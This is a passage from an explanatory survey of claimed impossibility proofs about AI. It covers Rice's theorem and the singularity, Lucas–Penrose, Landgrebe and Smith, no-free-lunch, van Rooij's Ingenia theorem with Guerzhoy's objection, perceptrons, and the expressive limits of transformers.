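Rice's theorem concerns a checker that has to handle arbitrary programs, but engineers choose which programs to build, and they can design one to be easy to check. If FIRE is a command to a weapon, for example, they can send all of the program's output through a filter that deletes the word. Anyone can then verify that the word will never get out, however complicated the rest of the program is. A checker for arbitrary programs can still be useful if it is allowed to answer "don't know", as long as its other answers are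 always right.

### The claim that Turing refuted the singularity

The technological *singularity* is a hypothetical point after which AI develops so fast that people can no longer control or reverse the process. In September 2026 RBC-Ukraine, citing the French science site Futura, reported that the theorems of Turing and Rice refute the idea. The argument is that AGI would be a computing system, so it couldn't tell in advance whether an arbitrary problem has a solution, and that no one could build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safety in all conditions.

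Part of this is right. No machine can solve every problem, and the article attributes the opposite belief to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil.

But a singularity doesn't require a machine that solves every problem. It requires a series of machines, each better than the last at designing its successor. A machine could be a thousand times better than people at engineering and still have no general method for the halting problem. The claim about safety is too broad as well, because Rice's theorem rules out one checker for all AIs and leaves open a proof that a particular AI is safe. (Such a proof may be very hard to find for other reasons.)

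The argument would also apply to people, who invented computers even though they can't tell in advance whether an arbitrary problem has a solution either, as nearly three centuries of work on Goldbach's conjecture illustrate.

### Five ways for a task to be impossible

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results of this general kind and sort them by mechanism, meaning the reason the task can't be done. They trace most of them to a mismatch in size, for example between a finite amount of experience and an infinite number of theories that fit it. Each of their five mechanisms leaves something possible:

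| Mechanism | Source of the impossibility | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules can't settle infinitely many questions, some of them about the rules | Halting problem, Rice's theorem | Settling particular cases |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Inferring a machine's inner state when two states give identical outputs | Collecting other kinds of data |
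| Induction | Many patterns fit the same finite experience | "No free lunch" theorems | Learning well where the patterns suit the learner |
| Trade-offs | Several goals conflict | Arrow's theorem, that no ranked voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions | Giving up one of the goals |
| Intractability | A solution exists but takes too much time or memory | NP-hard problems, if no fast method exists | Solving small, typical or approximate versions |

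Results proved by deduction usually rely on self-reference, as when the program D runs on its own text. Some proofs that language models must make errors also use self-reference.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also record whether each result has a rigorous proof, and some of the most dramatic ones fall short. They mark the "unexplainability" of AI as unproven, note that the proof of its "uncontrollability" holds under degenerate conditions, and ask how to define "superhuman" in the "unpredictability of superhuman AI". They give only proof sketches for the three results they add. Their firmest conclusion is that the deduction results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which limits what anyone can promise about a machine more than what the machine can do.

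The survey assumes that intelligent behaviour which achieves its goals is computable, so it can't help decide whether machines could match people. Deciding that would require a theorem that limits every computer but not the human mind. John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose believed they had found one.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Their starting point is a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F. That would amount to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it can't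 prove G, and G is true.

A person who follows this reasoning seems to see that G is true, although F can't prove it. Turing himself considered what the mind is doing at such moments in his doctoral work of 1938, as Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, notes. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could do the same. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

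1. Suppose a machine can establish exactly the same truths of arithmetic as a human mathematician. Then those truths are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can know that F is consistent.
4. If F is consistent, then G is true and F can't prove it. (This is Gödel's theorem.)
5. From 3 and 4, the mathematician can establish that G is true.
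6. The machine can't establish G, because F can't prove it. This contradicts 1, so no machine can match the mathematician.

Premise 4 is a theorem, and the last two steps follow from the others. The weak points are the first three premises.

Premise 2 is doubtful because good mathematicians do contradict themselves. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic to support arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him it contained a contradiction.

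Premise 3 is worse, because F can itself prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". To prove G, it needs only a proof of its own consistency, which, by another theorem of Gödel's, no consistent system of this kind can give. So the mathematician can outdo the machine only if she knows that F is consistent, and Lucas and Penrose have to assume that she does. But F would be the complete set of rules for her mathematical thinking, and nobody knows how to write those rules down, let alone check them for contradictions.

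The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

Armstrong and colleagues identified a hidden assumption in Premise 1, that a running program is like an all-knowing formal system. A formal system proves everything that follows from its axioms and nothing else. The chips that run a language model follow exact rules, but the sentences the model prints aren't theorems of those rules. It may call 91 a prime number in one reply and correct itself in the next. It can also print G and give Gödel's reasons for believing it.

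It also isn't clear which mathematician premise 1 is about. Rapaport quotes the logician Stewart Shapiro, who asks what sort of machine, what outputs and what sort of human such comparisons involve. A real mathematician establishes a finite number of truths before she dies, and for any finite list there is a machine that could print it. The argument therefore has to be about an immortal mathematician who never makes a lasting mistake, and nobody knows what she could prove.

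Penrose replied to most of this. He granted that mathematicians make mistakes, but said that they can correct them, and that his argument concerns what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. He also pointed out that a machine that learns and changes its mind is still carrying out a computation, even if its surroundings are part of the calculation, and that the statements it would eventually endorse with full confidence therefore form a formal system.

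This second reply largely repairs premise 1 but weakens premise 3. F is now the set of a learning machine's final opinions, and knowing that this set is consistent is even harder than knowing that the axioms in a textbook are.

Penrose accepted that mathematicians might be running a sound program that nobody could know to be sound. He thought this implausible because natural selection would not have favored a special program for advanced mathematics in early humans. But the same objection applies to a mathematical ability that no program can reproduce. In either case, the ability is probably a by-product of something more useful.

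In 1994 Penrose added a version of the argument that doesn't require a separate check of F. In it, a mathematician assumes that she is F. She trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that F plus this assumption is sound, and therefore that the enlarged system's Gödel statement is true. But the enlarged system can't prove this statement, even though it should be able to prove everything she can establish under the assumption. Penrose concluded that she isn't F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the faulty assumption is her complete trust in her own soundness, which leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

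People still draw larger conclusions from Gödel's theorem than it supports. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, applies a version of the theorem to AI systems, legal systems and economic models, and concludes that none of them can discover by itself that it has limits. But the standard formal system for arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, there is a statement it can't prove. The draft also treats provability as something a computer can decide, because a computer can list all the proofs. Searching that list will eventually confirm that a statement is provable if it has a proof, but the search may never end if it doesn't, which is the halting problem again.

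### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The argument that Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, put forward doesn't depend on anyone's consistency. Its main steps are:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
2. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
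3. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to model it. They distinguish technical impossibility, which new technology might remove, from physical and mathematical impossibility. They claim the mathematical kind, and the halting problem is one of their examples of it. They also apply the conclusion to animals, arguing that no machine will ever have the general intelligence of a crow.

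The argument depends mostly on step 3. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, defend it by contrasting complex systems with "logic systems" such as steam engines and computers. The variables that describe a complex system can change, as when a child learns to walk. Its behaviour never settles into a regular pattern and also changes with its surroundings. A model that learns from data needs samples representative of the cases it will later be used on, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no record of a complex system can provide them.

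Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility, because their argument differs in kind from Turing's proof. Turing assumed that a solution existed and derived a contradiction, while Landgrebe and Smith review the known methods of modelling and argue that each one fails. They rule out new methods by arguing that these would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport points out that early hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. He adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on for the theory of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

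He also rejects step 1, and compares the whole argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

Events since 2021 have tested part of the argument. The 2021 paper calls a machine capable of long, spontaneous, humanlike conversation "unreachable", on the grounds that recorded conversations are never adequate training data. A year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on recorded text. Although Rapaport thinks ChatGPT understands nothing, he wrote in 2023 that it arguably gives replies appropriate to a conversation as a whole.

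Landgrebe and Smith can answer that they predicted mistakes of a kind no person would make, and language models still make some. But imperfect samples were evidently good enough for conversations that millions of people find useful, so step 3 holds only if "model" means a nearly perfect model. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the core argument and applies it to language models.

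Their prediction that no machine will match an insect has held up better, partly because they take from Rodney Brooks a definition of intelligence that requires a robot to sense its surroundings well enough to keep itself alive and reproduce.

### The brain as an existence proof

Landgrebe and Smith argue that language is too complex for any mathematical theory. Rapaport responds by asking why an AI couldn't use language, since people manage to. This is a short version of an argument common among optimists, that the brain is an existence proof of AGI.

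For the class of all physical systems, the argument works. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is possible with those resources. The brain is no evidence about levels far above the human one. And to get from brains to digital computers, the argument needs four more premises:

1. The physics that matters for thought is computable, meaning that a computer could calculate it as accurately as necessary.
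2. A simulation of a brain would perform as well as a brain.
3. The simulation would fit on a computer that people can build.
4. People can find the right program, or another one that does as well.

The first premise is plausible but unproven. As far as anyone knows, computers can approximate the established laws of physics to any desired precision, but physics is incomplete. Penrose suggests that the brain uses a process, connected with quantum gravity, that no computer can simulate, but no experiment has found such a process.

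Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model of a complex system soon diverges from the system. This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next week, but a simulated brain only has to behave as some competent person might. Rapaport, crediting a colleague, points out that human-level intelligence is a range.

Some people reject the second premise because a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculation of 12 × 12 still gives 144, and Rapaport argues that thinking is like calculation in this respect. As with the Chinese Room, one can make a claim about performance without deciding whether the simulation would be conscious.

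The third premise depends on how much detail a brain simulation needs. A simulation of every molecule might be far too large for any computer that people could build. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who observes that a balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of gas is doing. If thought depends only on larger-scale features, such as which nerve cells fire and when, a simulation would need much less computing power. Only research on brains can settle which details matter, since the fact that brains exist doesn't reveal this.

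Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if it succeeds, is an objection to the fourth premise. It would show that nobody can write a model of the brain, but a program that nobody knows how to write could still exist. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people still don't understand feathers but can fly. Training can produce programs that nobody could write by hand, though some theorists argue that learning humanlike behaviour from data is itself intractable.

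## Proofs about learning from data

Engineers build a language model by choosing a learning method and giving it examples, from which the method produces the program. So a proof that no method can learn humanlike behaviour from examples would count against most of what AI companies now do, even if a program that behaves that way exists. People have drawn such conclusions from the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s and, more recently, from a theorem about learning to imitate people.

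### No free lunch

A no-free-lunch theorem states that, averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well. Brcic and Yampolskiy list two such theorems as rigorously proved, one for learning from examples and one for optimisation (the search for the best of many options). Anyone can check the learning theorem by hand in a very small case.

Suppose there are four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each has the label 0 or 1. A function gives every input a label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. A learner sees the labels of the first three inputs and has to guess the fourth. If the three labels are 0, 1 and 1, exactly two of the 16 functions fit them:

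| Input | Label the learner sees | "The digits differ" | "At least one digit is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | none | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each of four inputs is labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees three of the labels and guesses the fourth. There are 16 possible labelling functions. Any three labels fit two of them, which disagree about the fourth input, so a guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Since there are eight possible sets of three labels, any learner is right for eight of the 16 functions. Its average accuracy across all 16 is therefore 50%, whether it is a neural network, a mathematician or a coin toss.

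This result depends on giving all 16 functions equal weight in the average, which is the same as assuming that somebody chose each label by tossing a fair coin. The first three labels then carry no information about the fourth, and the theorem amounts to the fact that nobody can predict a fair coin. Most of what people want to predict isn't like that. For example, a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog if one pixel changes.

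Suppose instead that the label depends on at most one of the two digits. Only six functions qualify: always 0, always 1, the first digit, the first digit reversed, the second digit, and the second digit reversed. No two of them agree on all of the first three inputs, so three labels are enough to identify the function. A learner that assumes this structure gets the fourth label right for all six. Of the other ten functions, it gets the fourth label right for only two, so its total is still eight out of 16.

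That assumption is an *inductive bias*, an assumption built into a learning method that makes it prefer some patterns to others. Every learner that does better than chance on unseen cases has a bias that suits those cases, and would do worse than chance in some other imaginable world. The theorem doesn't show which biases suit the actual world. The Legg–Hutter measure has a best agent because it gives simple environments more weight. Brcic and Yampolskiy also list results showing free lunches in some settings, such as optimisation in continuous spaces.

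Edmonds's conclusion that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance therefore rules out only a learner that needs no assumptions about the world and a machine that is best at everything imaginable. Armstrong and colleagues judge that it barely constrains the future. The theorem also applies to people. On average over the 16 functions, a person does no better than the coin. So if people learn well, it is because their biases fit their surroundings, and the theorem does not rule out a machine with the same biases.

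### Dr Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a much more specific argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Unlike Penrose, they grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They argue that finding it by machine learning is *intractable*, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the program must handle that nobody could ever supply them.

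The proof concerns a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia's examples of human behaviour contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The candidate programs may all run quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding the right one.

The formal version of the task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these ingredients:

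- s is a situation, written as a string of n binary digits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s.
- 𝒟 is the distribution from which Ingenia draws examples, each of them a situation paired with a behaviour.
- A is the program Ingenia is looking for, and A(s) is what it does in situation s. Its description can't be longer than some limit K, which represents the available storage.

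Ingenia has to find, with probability at least δ(n), a program A for which

$$h(A) \ \ge\ q + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here h(A) is the probability that the program does something a person might do, meaning that A(s) belongs to B_s, when s is a situation drawn at random from 𝒟. The score random behaviour would get is q, the size of B_s divided by the size of B, and ε(n) is a margin above that score. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if 1% of all behaviours would be humanlike in each situation, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to score only 1.01%. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts.

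This limit claim is properly stated, which is rare in this debate. C contains every learning method, R is polynomial time, T is to produce a humanlike program, and b is barely above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set b this low. They reason that if Ingenia can't reach it with perfect data, real engineers with messy data and higher ambitions can't succeed either.

### The reduction

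To prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, they use a *reduction*, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of a supply of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x perfectly.
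2. No program of length at most k predicts y with a probability higher than

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the second term is less than one in 10³⁰. So either there is a perfect rule or there is no short rule that beats a coin by any noticeable amount. One might expect the two cases to be easy to tell apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. A perfect rule may be so well hidden that its examples look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't already know it.

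The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the learning method on the examples many times, and collect the programs it produces.
4. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate one.
5. If this program does noticeably better than 50%, answer that a perfect rule exists. Otherwise, answer that there is none.

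If a perfect rule exists, each run has a small but real probability of finding a program that beats chance. Suppose that probability is one in 100. Then 1,000 runs would all fail only about once in 23,000 attempts. If there is no rule, no program of the permitted length can do noticeably better than 50%, so the test won't find one. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the learning method in step 1 can't exist, and call this the Ingenia theorem. (Strictly, the contradiction requires the assumption that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. Nobody has proved this, but most theorists believe it.)

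### "Decoys"

From the theorem they infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which can look humanlike without being anything like a human mind. They extend this to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each of these also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

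"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" addresses the objection that AI systems already work rather well. It argues that every real system comes from a fast procedure, or from a slow one that somebody stopped early, so none can have solved AI-by-Learning. It concludes that these systems must make a great many errors, and that anyone who finds them very humanlike hasn't tested them hard enough. It cites studies in which the likeness to humans disappeared under stricter tests.

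This answer assumes that the theorem applies to real systems, so it can't be a reason to believe that it does. It is also hard to reconcile with how low the theorem's standard is. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even this standard, which would mean that they are no better than chance at choosing humanlike behaviour. But a chatbot usually gives a sensible reply to a question, whereas a random string of letters almost never is one. The stricter tests show that AI systems differ from people, not that they perform at chance. A defender could reply that the theorem is about what happens as n grows, and that today's systems will fail in situations more complex than ordinary conversations. That may be true, but then their present performance is not evidence that the theorem is relevant to them.

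### Guerzhoy's objection

The most direct criticism of the proof is Guerzhoy's (2024) *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He accepts Hirahara's result and traces the error to the symbol 𝒟, which the proof uses with two meanings.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2 of the reduction, however, the learning method receives examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour but fail on these examples. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

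The appendix to their paper closes this gap by requiring the method to succeed for every 𝒟. Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work if the problem is read that way. But AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any quickly computable function from examples, rather than a problem about people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these functions can't be learned efficiently.

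The difference is easier to see in symbols, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

$$\text{What the proof shows:} \quad \forall M \ \exists \mathcal{D}: \ M \text{ fails on } \mathcal{D}$$

$$\text{What the conclusion needs:} \quad \forall M: \ M \text{ fails on } \mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}$$

If a proof shows only that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, that distribution may differ from method to method, and human behaviour needn't be among them. The no-free-lunch theorems leave the same gap, since they guarantee that every learner does badly on some distribution without identifying which one.

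Guerzhoy supports this with a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that reasoning must be faulty because it leads to a false conclusion. The proof uses no fact about human beings, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The same reasoning would then imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012.

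The proof doesn't depend on how narrow the task is, so it wouldn't help van Rooij and colleagues to answer that ImageNet is a narrow task, unlike human perception in general. Guerzhoy grants that image recognition as a whole isn't a solved problem, but he also offers a clear counterexample in the task of deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn this from a modest number of examples, although the proof would imply that it can't.

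### Hard problems with easy cases

His other comparison is with SAT, one of the best-known NP-hard problems. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "a or b or not c". Nobody knows a method that is fast on every list of conditions.

If no condition has more than two variables, the problem is called 2-SAT, and it is easy. The condition "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. Choosing a value for one variable forces the values of others, and a program can follow the chain until it ends or runs into a contradiction. After a contradiction, it tries the opposite value, and if that fails too, no solution exists. With three variables in a condition, the chain branches. If a is false, "a or b or c" leaves open whether b or c is true, and the number of combinations to check can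 double repeatedly.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a large family of learning problems has no fast general solution. Guerzhoy thinks they then wrongly treat one member of that family, learning human behaviour, as hard without examining its structure. This would be like calling a 2-SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-hard. Every 2-SAT problem is a SAT problem, but its restricted structure allows it to be solved in polynomial time.

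Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A model of how people play chess can disregard almost every string of symbols, because people mostly make legal moves. Photographs of natural scenes also have regularities at every scale. These regularities rule out most distributions before learning starts. The remaining task may still be hard, but the worst case is a poor guide to how hard it is.

The same point undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as the one Ingenia faces under ideal conditions. Perfect data and a low standard for success make her task easier than the real one, but having to handle every possible distribution may make it much harder. Without knowing which effect is larger, one can't infer anything about real engineers.

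Guerzhoy hasn't shown that human behaviour can be learned efficiently, and he doesn't claim to have. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable. He also doesn't claim that their own proof can be repaired.

### The defence, and the 2026 restatement

One possible defence is that 𝒟 isn't completely arbitrary, because the proof only covers *polytime-sampleable* distributions, which a computer can generate examples from quickly. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a post on X by van Rooij imply that this restriction is significant. Human behaviour meets the restriction if thinking is a fast computation.

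The restriction also allows many distributions that no human being would produce. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles a string so thoroughly that nobody knows how to predict the result without running the function. A computer can generate millions of examples in seconds, but a learner that doesn't know the function would not learn to predict its output from them. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown that such distributions arise naturally in human behaviour. So the restriction still includes the cases that make learning hard in general, without connecting them to people.

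*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by members of the same group, repeats the claim in stronger terms and doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection. It cites the theorem as proof that creating AGI through machine learning would take astronomical resources, and predicts that the sun will die before that happens. It also warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants in experiments.

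The prediction about the sun wouldn't follow even if the theorem applied to human behaviour. NP-hardness doesn't determine how many years it takes to solve a problem of a particular size. To compare the search for AGI with the roughly five billion years the sun has left, we would need to know how large n is for a human life and how long the best method would take at that size, and the theorem gives neither number. The warning to psychologists is better supported because it doesn't depend on the theorem. A system can be highly capable and still be a bad stand-in for a human participant if it reaches its answers in a different way.

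### What a repaired proof would need

A proof that human behaviour in particular is intractable to learn would first need a mathematical description of that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues define 𝒟 only in words, as the behaviours people may display in various situations, and a reduction can't use that definition. They could try to show that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that such a result would be highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues' paper doesn't contain it.

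A more promising route might be to look for an unlearnable part of human behaviour. With pen and paper, people can carry out practically any algorithm, so perhaps some of the things they do are as hard to learn as a hash function. Guerzhoy argues that learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps that people write down, and that without those steps the task may be impossible for reasons that have no bearing on intelligence. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. The algorithms that people actually carry out may also be mostly well-known ones, in which case the training data could contain the code for them. A repaired proof would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important.

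It would also have to deal with inductive bias. The network that did well on ImageNet in 2012 was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. A detector for a 3 × 3 patch of a black-and-white image needs only nine adjustable numbers, while a unit connected to every pixel in a 200 × 200 image needs 40,000. The design assumes that an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. The network learns from photographs so well because this assumption holds for them, though it fails for most imaginable sets of images.

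According to a 2024 report in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch site about language and literature, Van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This leaves open whether it holds with such assumptions, which engineers make whenever they choose a design. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody may ever find the right assumptions for general intelligence, but he knows of no proof that they can't be found.

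Children's learning is some evidence that suitable assumptions exist. A child takes about 20 years to learn to behave like the adults around her, and anyone who grants that cognition is computation should presumably count her learning as computation too. She has advantages that Ingenia lacks, because she can act on the world and be corrected, and because evolution has shaped her brain. But an evolved head start is itself an inductive bias, and the theorem allows Ingenia any method. The child's success suggests that at least one possible learner can learn human behaviour, though it doesn't show that engineers can find an equivalent bias.

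Guerzhoy argues, as the philosopher David Hume did, that learning from the past works only because the universe happens to be regular enough, and no theorem guarantees that it is. So a proof that machines can't learn to match people in this universe would need at least one premise about the universe itself, and that premise could come only from observation.

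## Proofs about particular AI designs

A proof about a single design needs no premise about the universe, because engineers can write down exactly how the design works. The proof can be rigorous and still imply little about machines in general, since somebody can build a machine with a different design.

### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began building learning machines that he called perceptrons. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can't do. Its best-remembered result is about the simplest kind, a single *threshold unit*. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

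Exclusive-or (XOR) is the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ computed it, four inequalities would have to hold, one for each pair of inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}
(0,0) \to 0: &\quad 0 \le \theta \\
(1,0) \to 1: &\quad w_1 > \theta \\
(0,1) \to 1: &\quad w_2 > \theta \\
(1,1) \to 0: &\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No training method or amount of data can therefore make a threshold unit get all four cases right. It can get at most three, for example with both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5.

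Two more units remove the limit. In the table, units A and B read the inputs, and unit C reads only the outputs of A and B:

| Inputs | A: x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | B: x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | C: A − B > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B form a *hidden layer*, a layer between the inputs and the output. Minsky and Papert knew that hidden layers help. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the hidden units. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile", but they offered this as an intuition for others to check, not as a theorem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train hidden layers, and XOR was one of their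 test problems.

The popular story that the book killed neural network research for more than a decade is too simple, according to the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed people from both sides for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). Some leading groups had already moved to other work in the 1960s because they couldn't train networks with several adjustable layers, and a few researchers carried on after 1969. He attributes much of the book's effect to people reading it as proof that the whole approach was a dead end, which the theorems didn't show.

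### Transformers that answer at once

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions before it. The layer processes all positions of a prompt at once, so transformers train quickly on many chips. One pass through all the layers produces one new token.

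The design that allows this speed also limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a network of threshold units can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, using a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows as a power of the input length n. The problems that such networks can solve form the class TC⁰. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have a precision of about log n bits, which is more generous than the fixed precision of real models.

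Tracking shuffled cups shows why a fixed number of layers might be too few. If someone rearranges five cups n times, finding their final order by following the rearrangements one by one takes n steps. A network with a fixed number of layers would have to combine the rearrangements in parallel, and theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for every n. Merrill and Sabharwal list harder tasks, such as solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar.

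Nobody has proved that these tasks lie outside TC⁰. If TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that have a polynomial-time method, a transformer might be able to solve these tasks in one pass. Nobody has even proved that SAT, an NP-hard problem, lies outside TC⁰. Few theorists expect TC⁰ to be that powerful, but this limit on transformers depends on a conjecture, unlike the one on threshold units.

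Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their result is about what happens as n grows, so a transformer may still solve every instance of a practical size. The proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output as it generates text, as chatbots do.

### Writing down intermediate steps

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model can therefore follow the cups by writing down their order after each rearrangement, so that each pass only has to work out a single move.

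How much this helps depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what happens at different lengths:

| Intermediate steps, for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those that need a working memory of about log n bits |
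| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P |

The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified design. Similarly, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no cap on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, because the tokens can record the machine's state and the contents of its tape. The only remaining limits are then those that apply to every computer. Engineers can also run the same layers repeatedly before the model answers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this alternative with written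 steps.

These positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Haotian Ye, who worked on an early proof of this kind, warned in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* that real models won't necessarily solve the problems that chain of thought lets them solve in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. So the theorems refute the claim that transformers can't do these tasks in principle, but they don't show that any particular model does them.

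### Composing two facts

Another group of proofs concerns how much information can move from one part of a prompt to another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers questions like "When was Frédéric Chopin's father born?", where one sentence of the prompt names the father and another gives his birthday. To answer, a model has to *compose* two functions, father-of and birthday-of. The paper proves that a single-layer transformer can't do this reliably if the prompt covers enough people.

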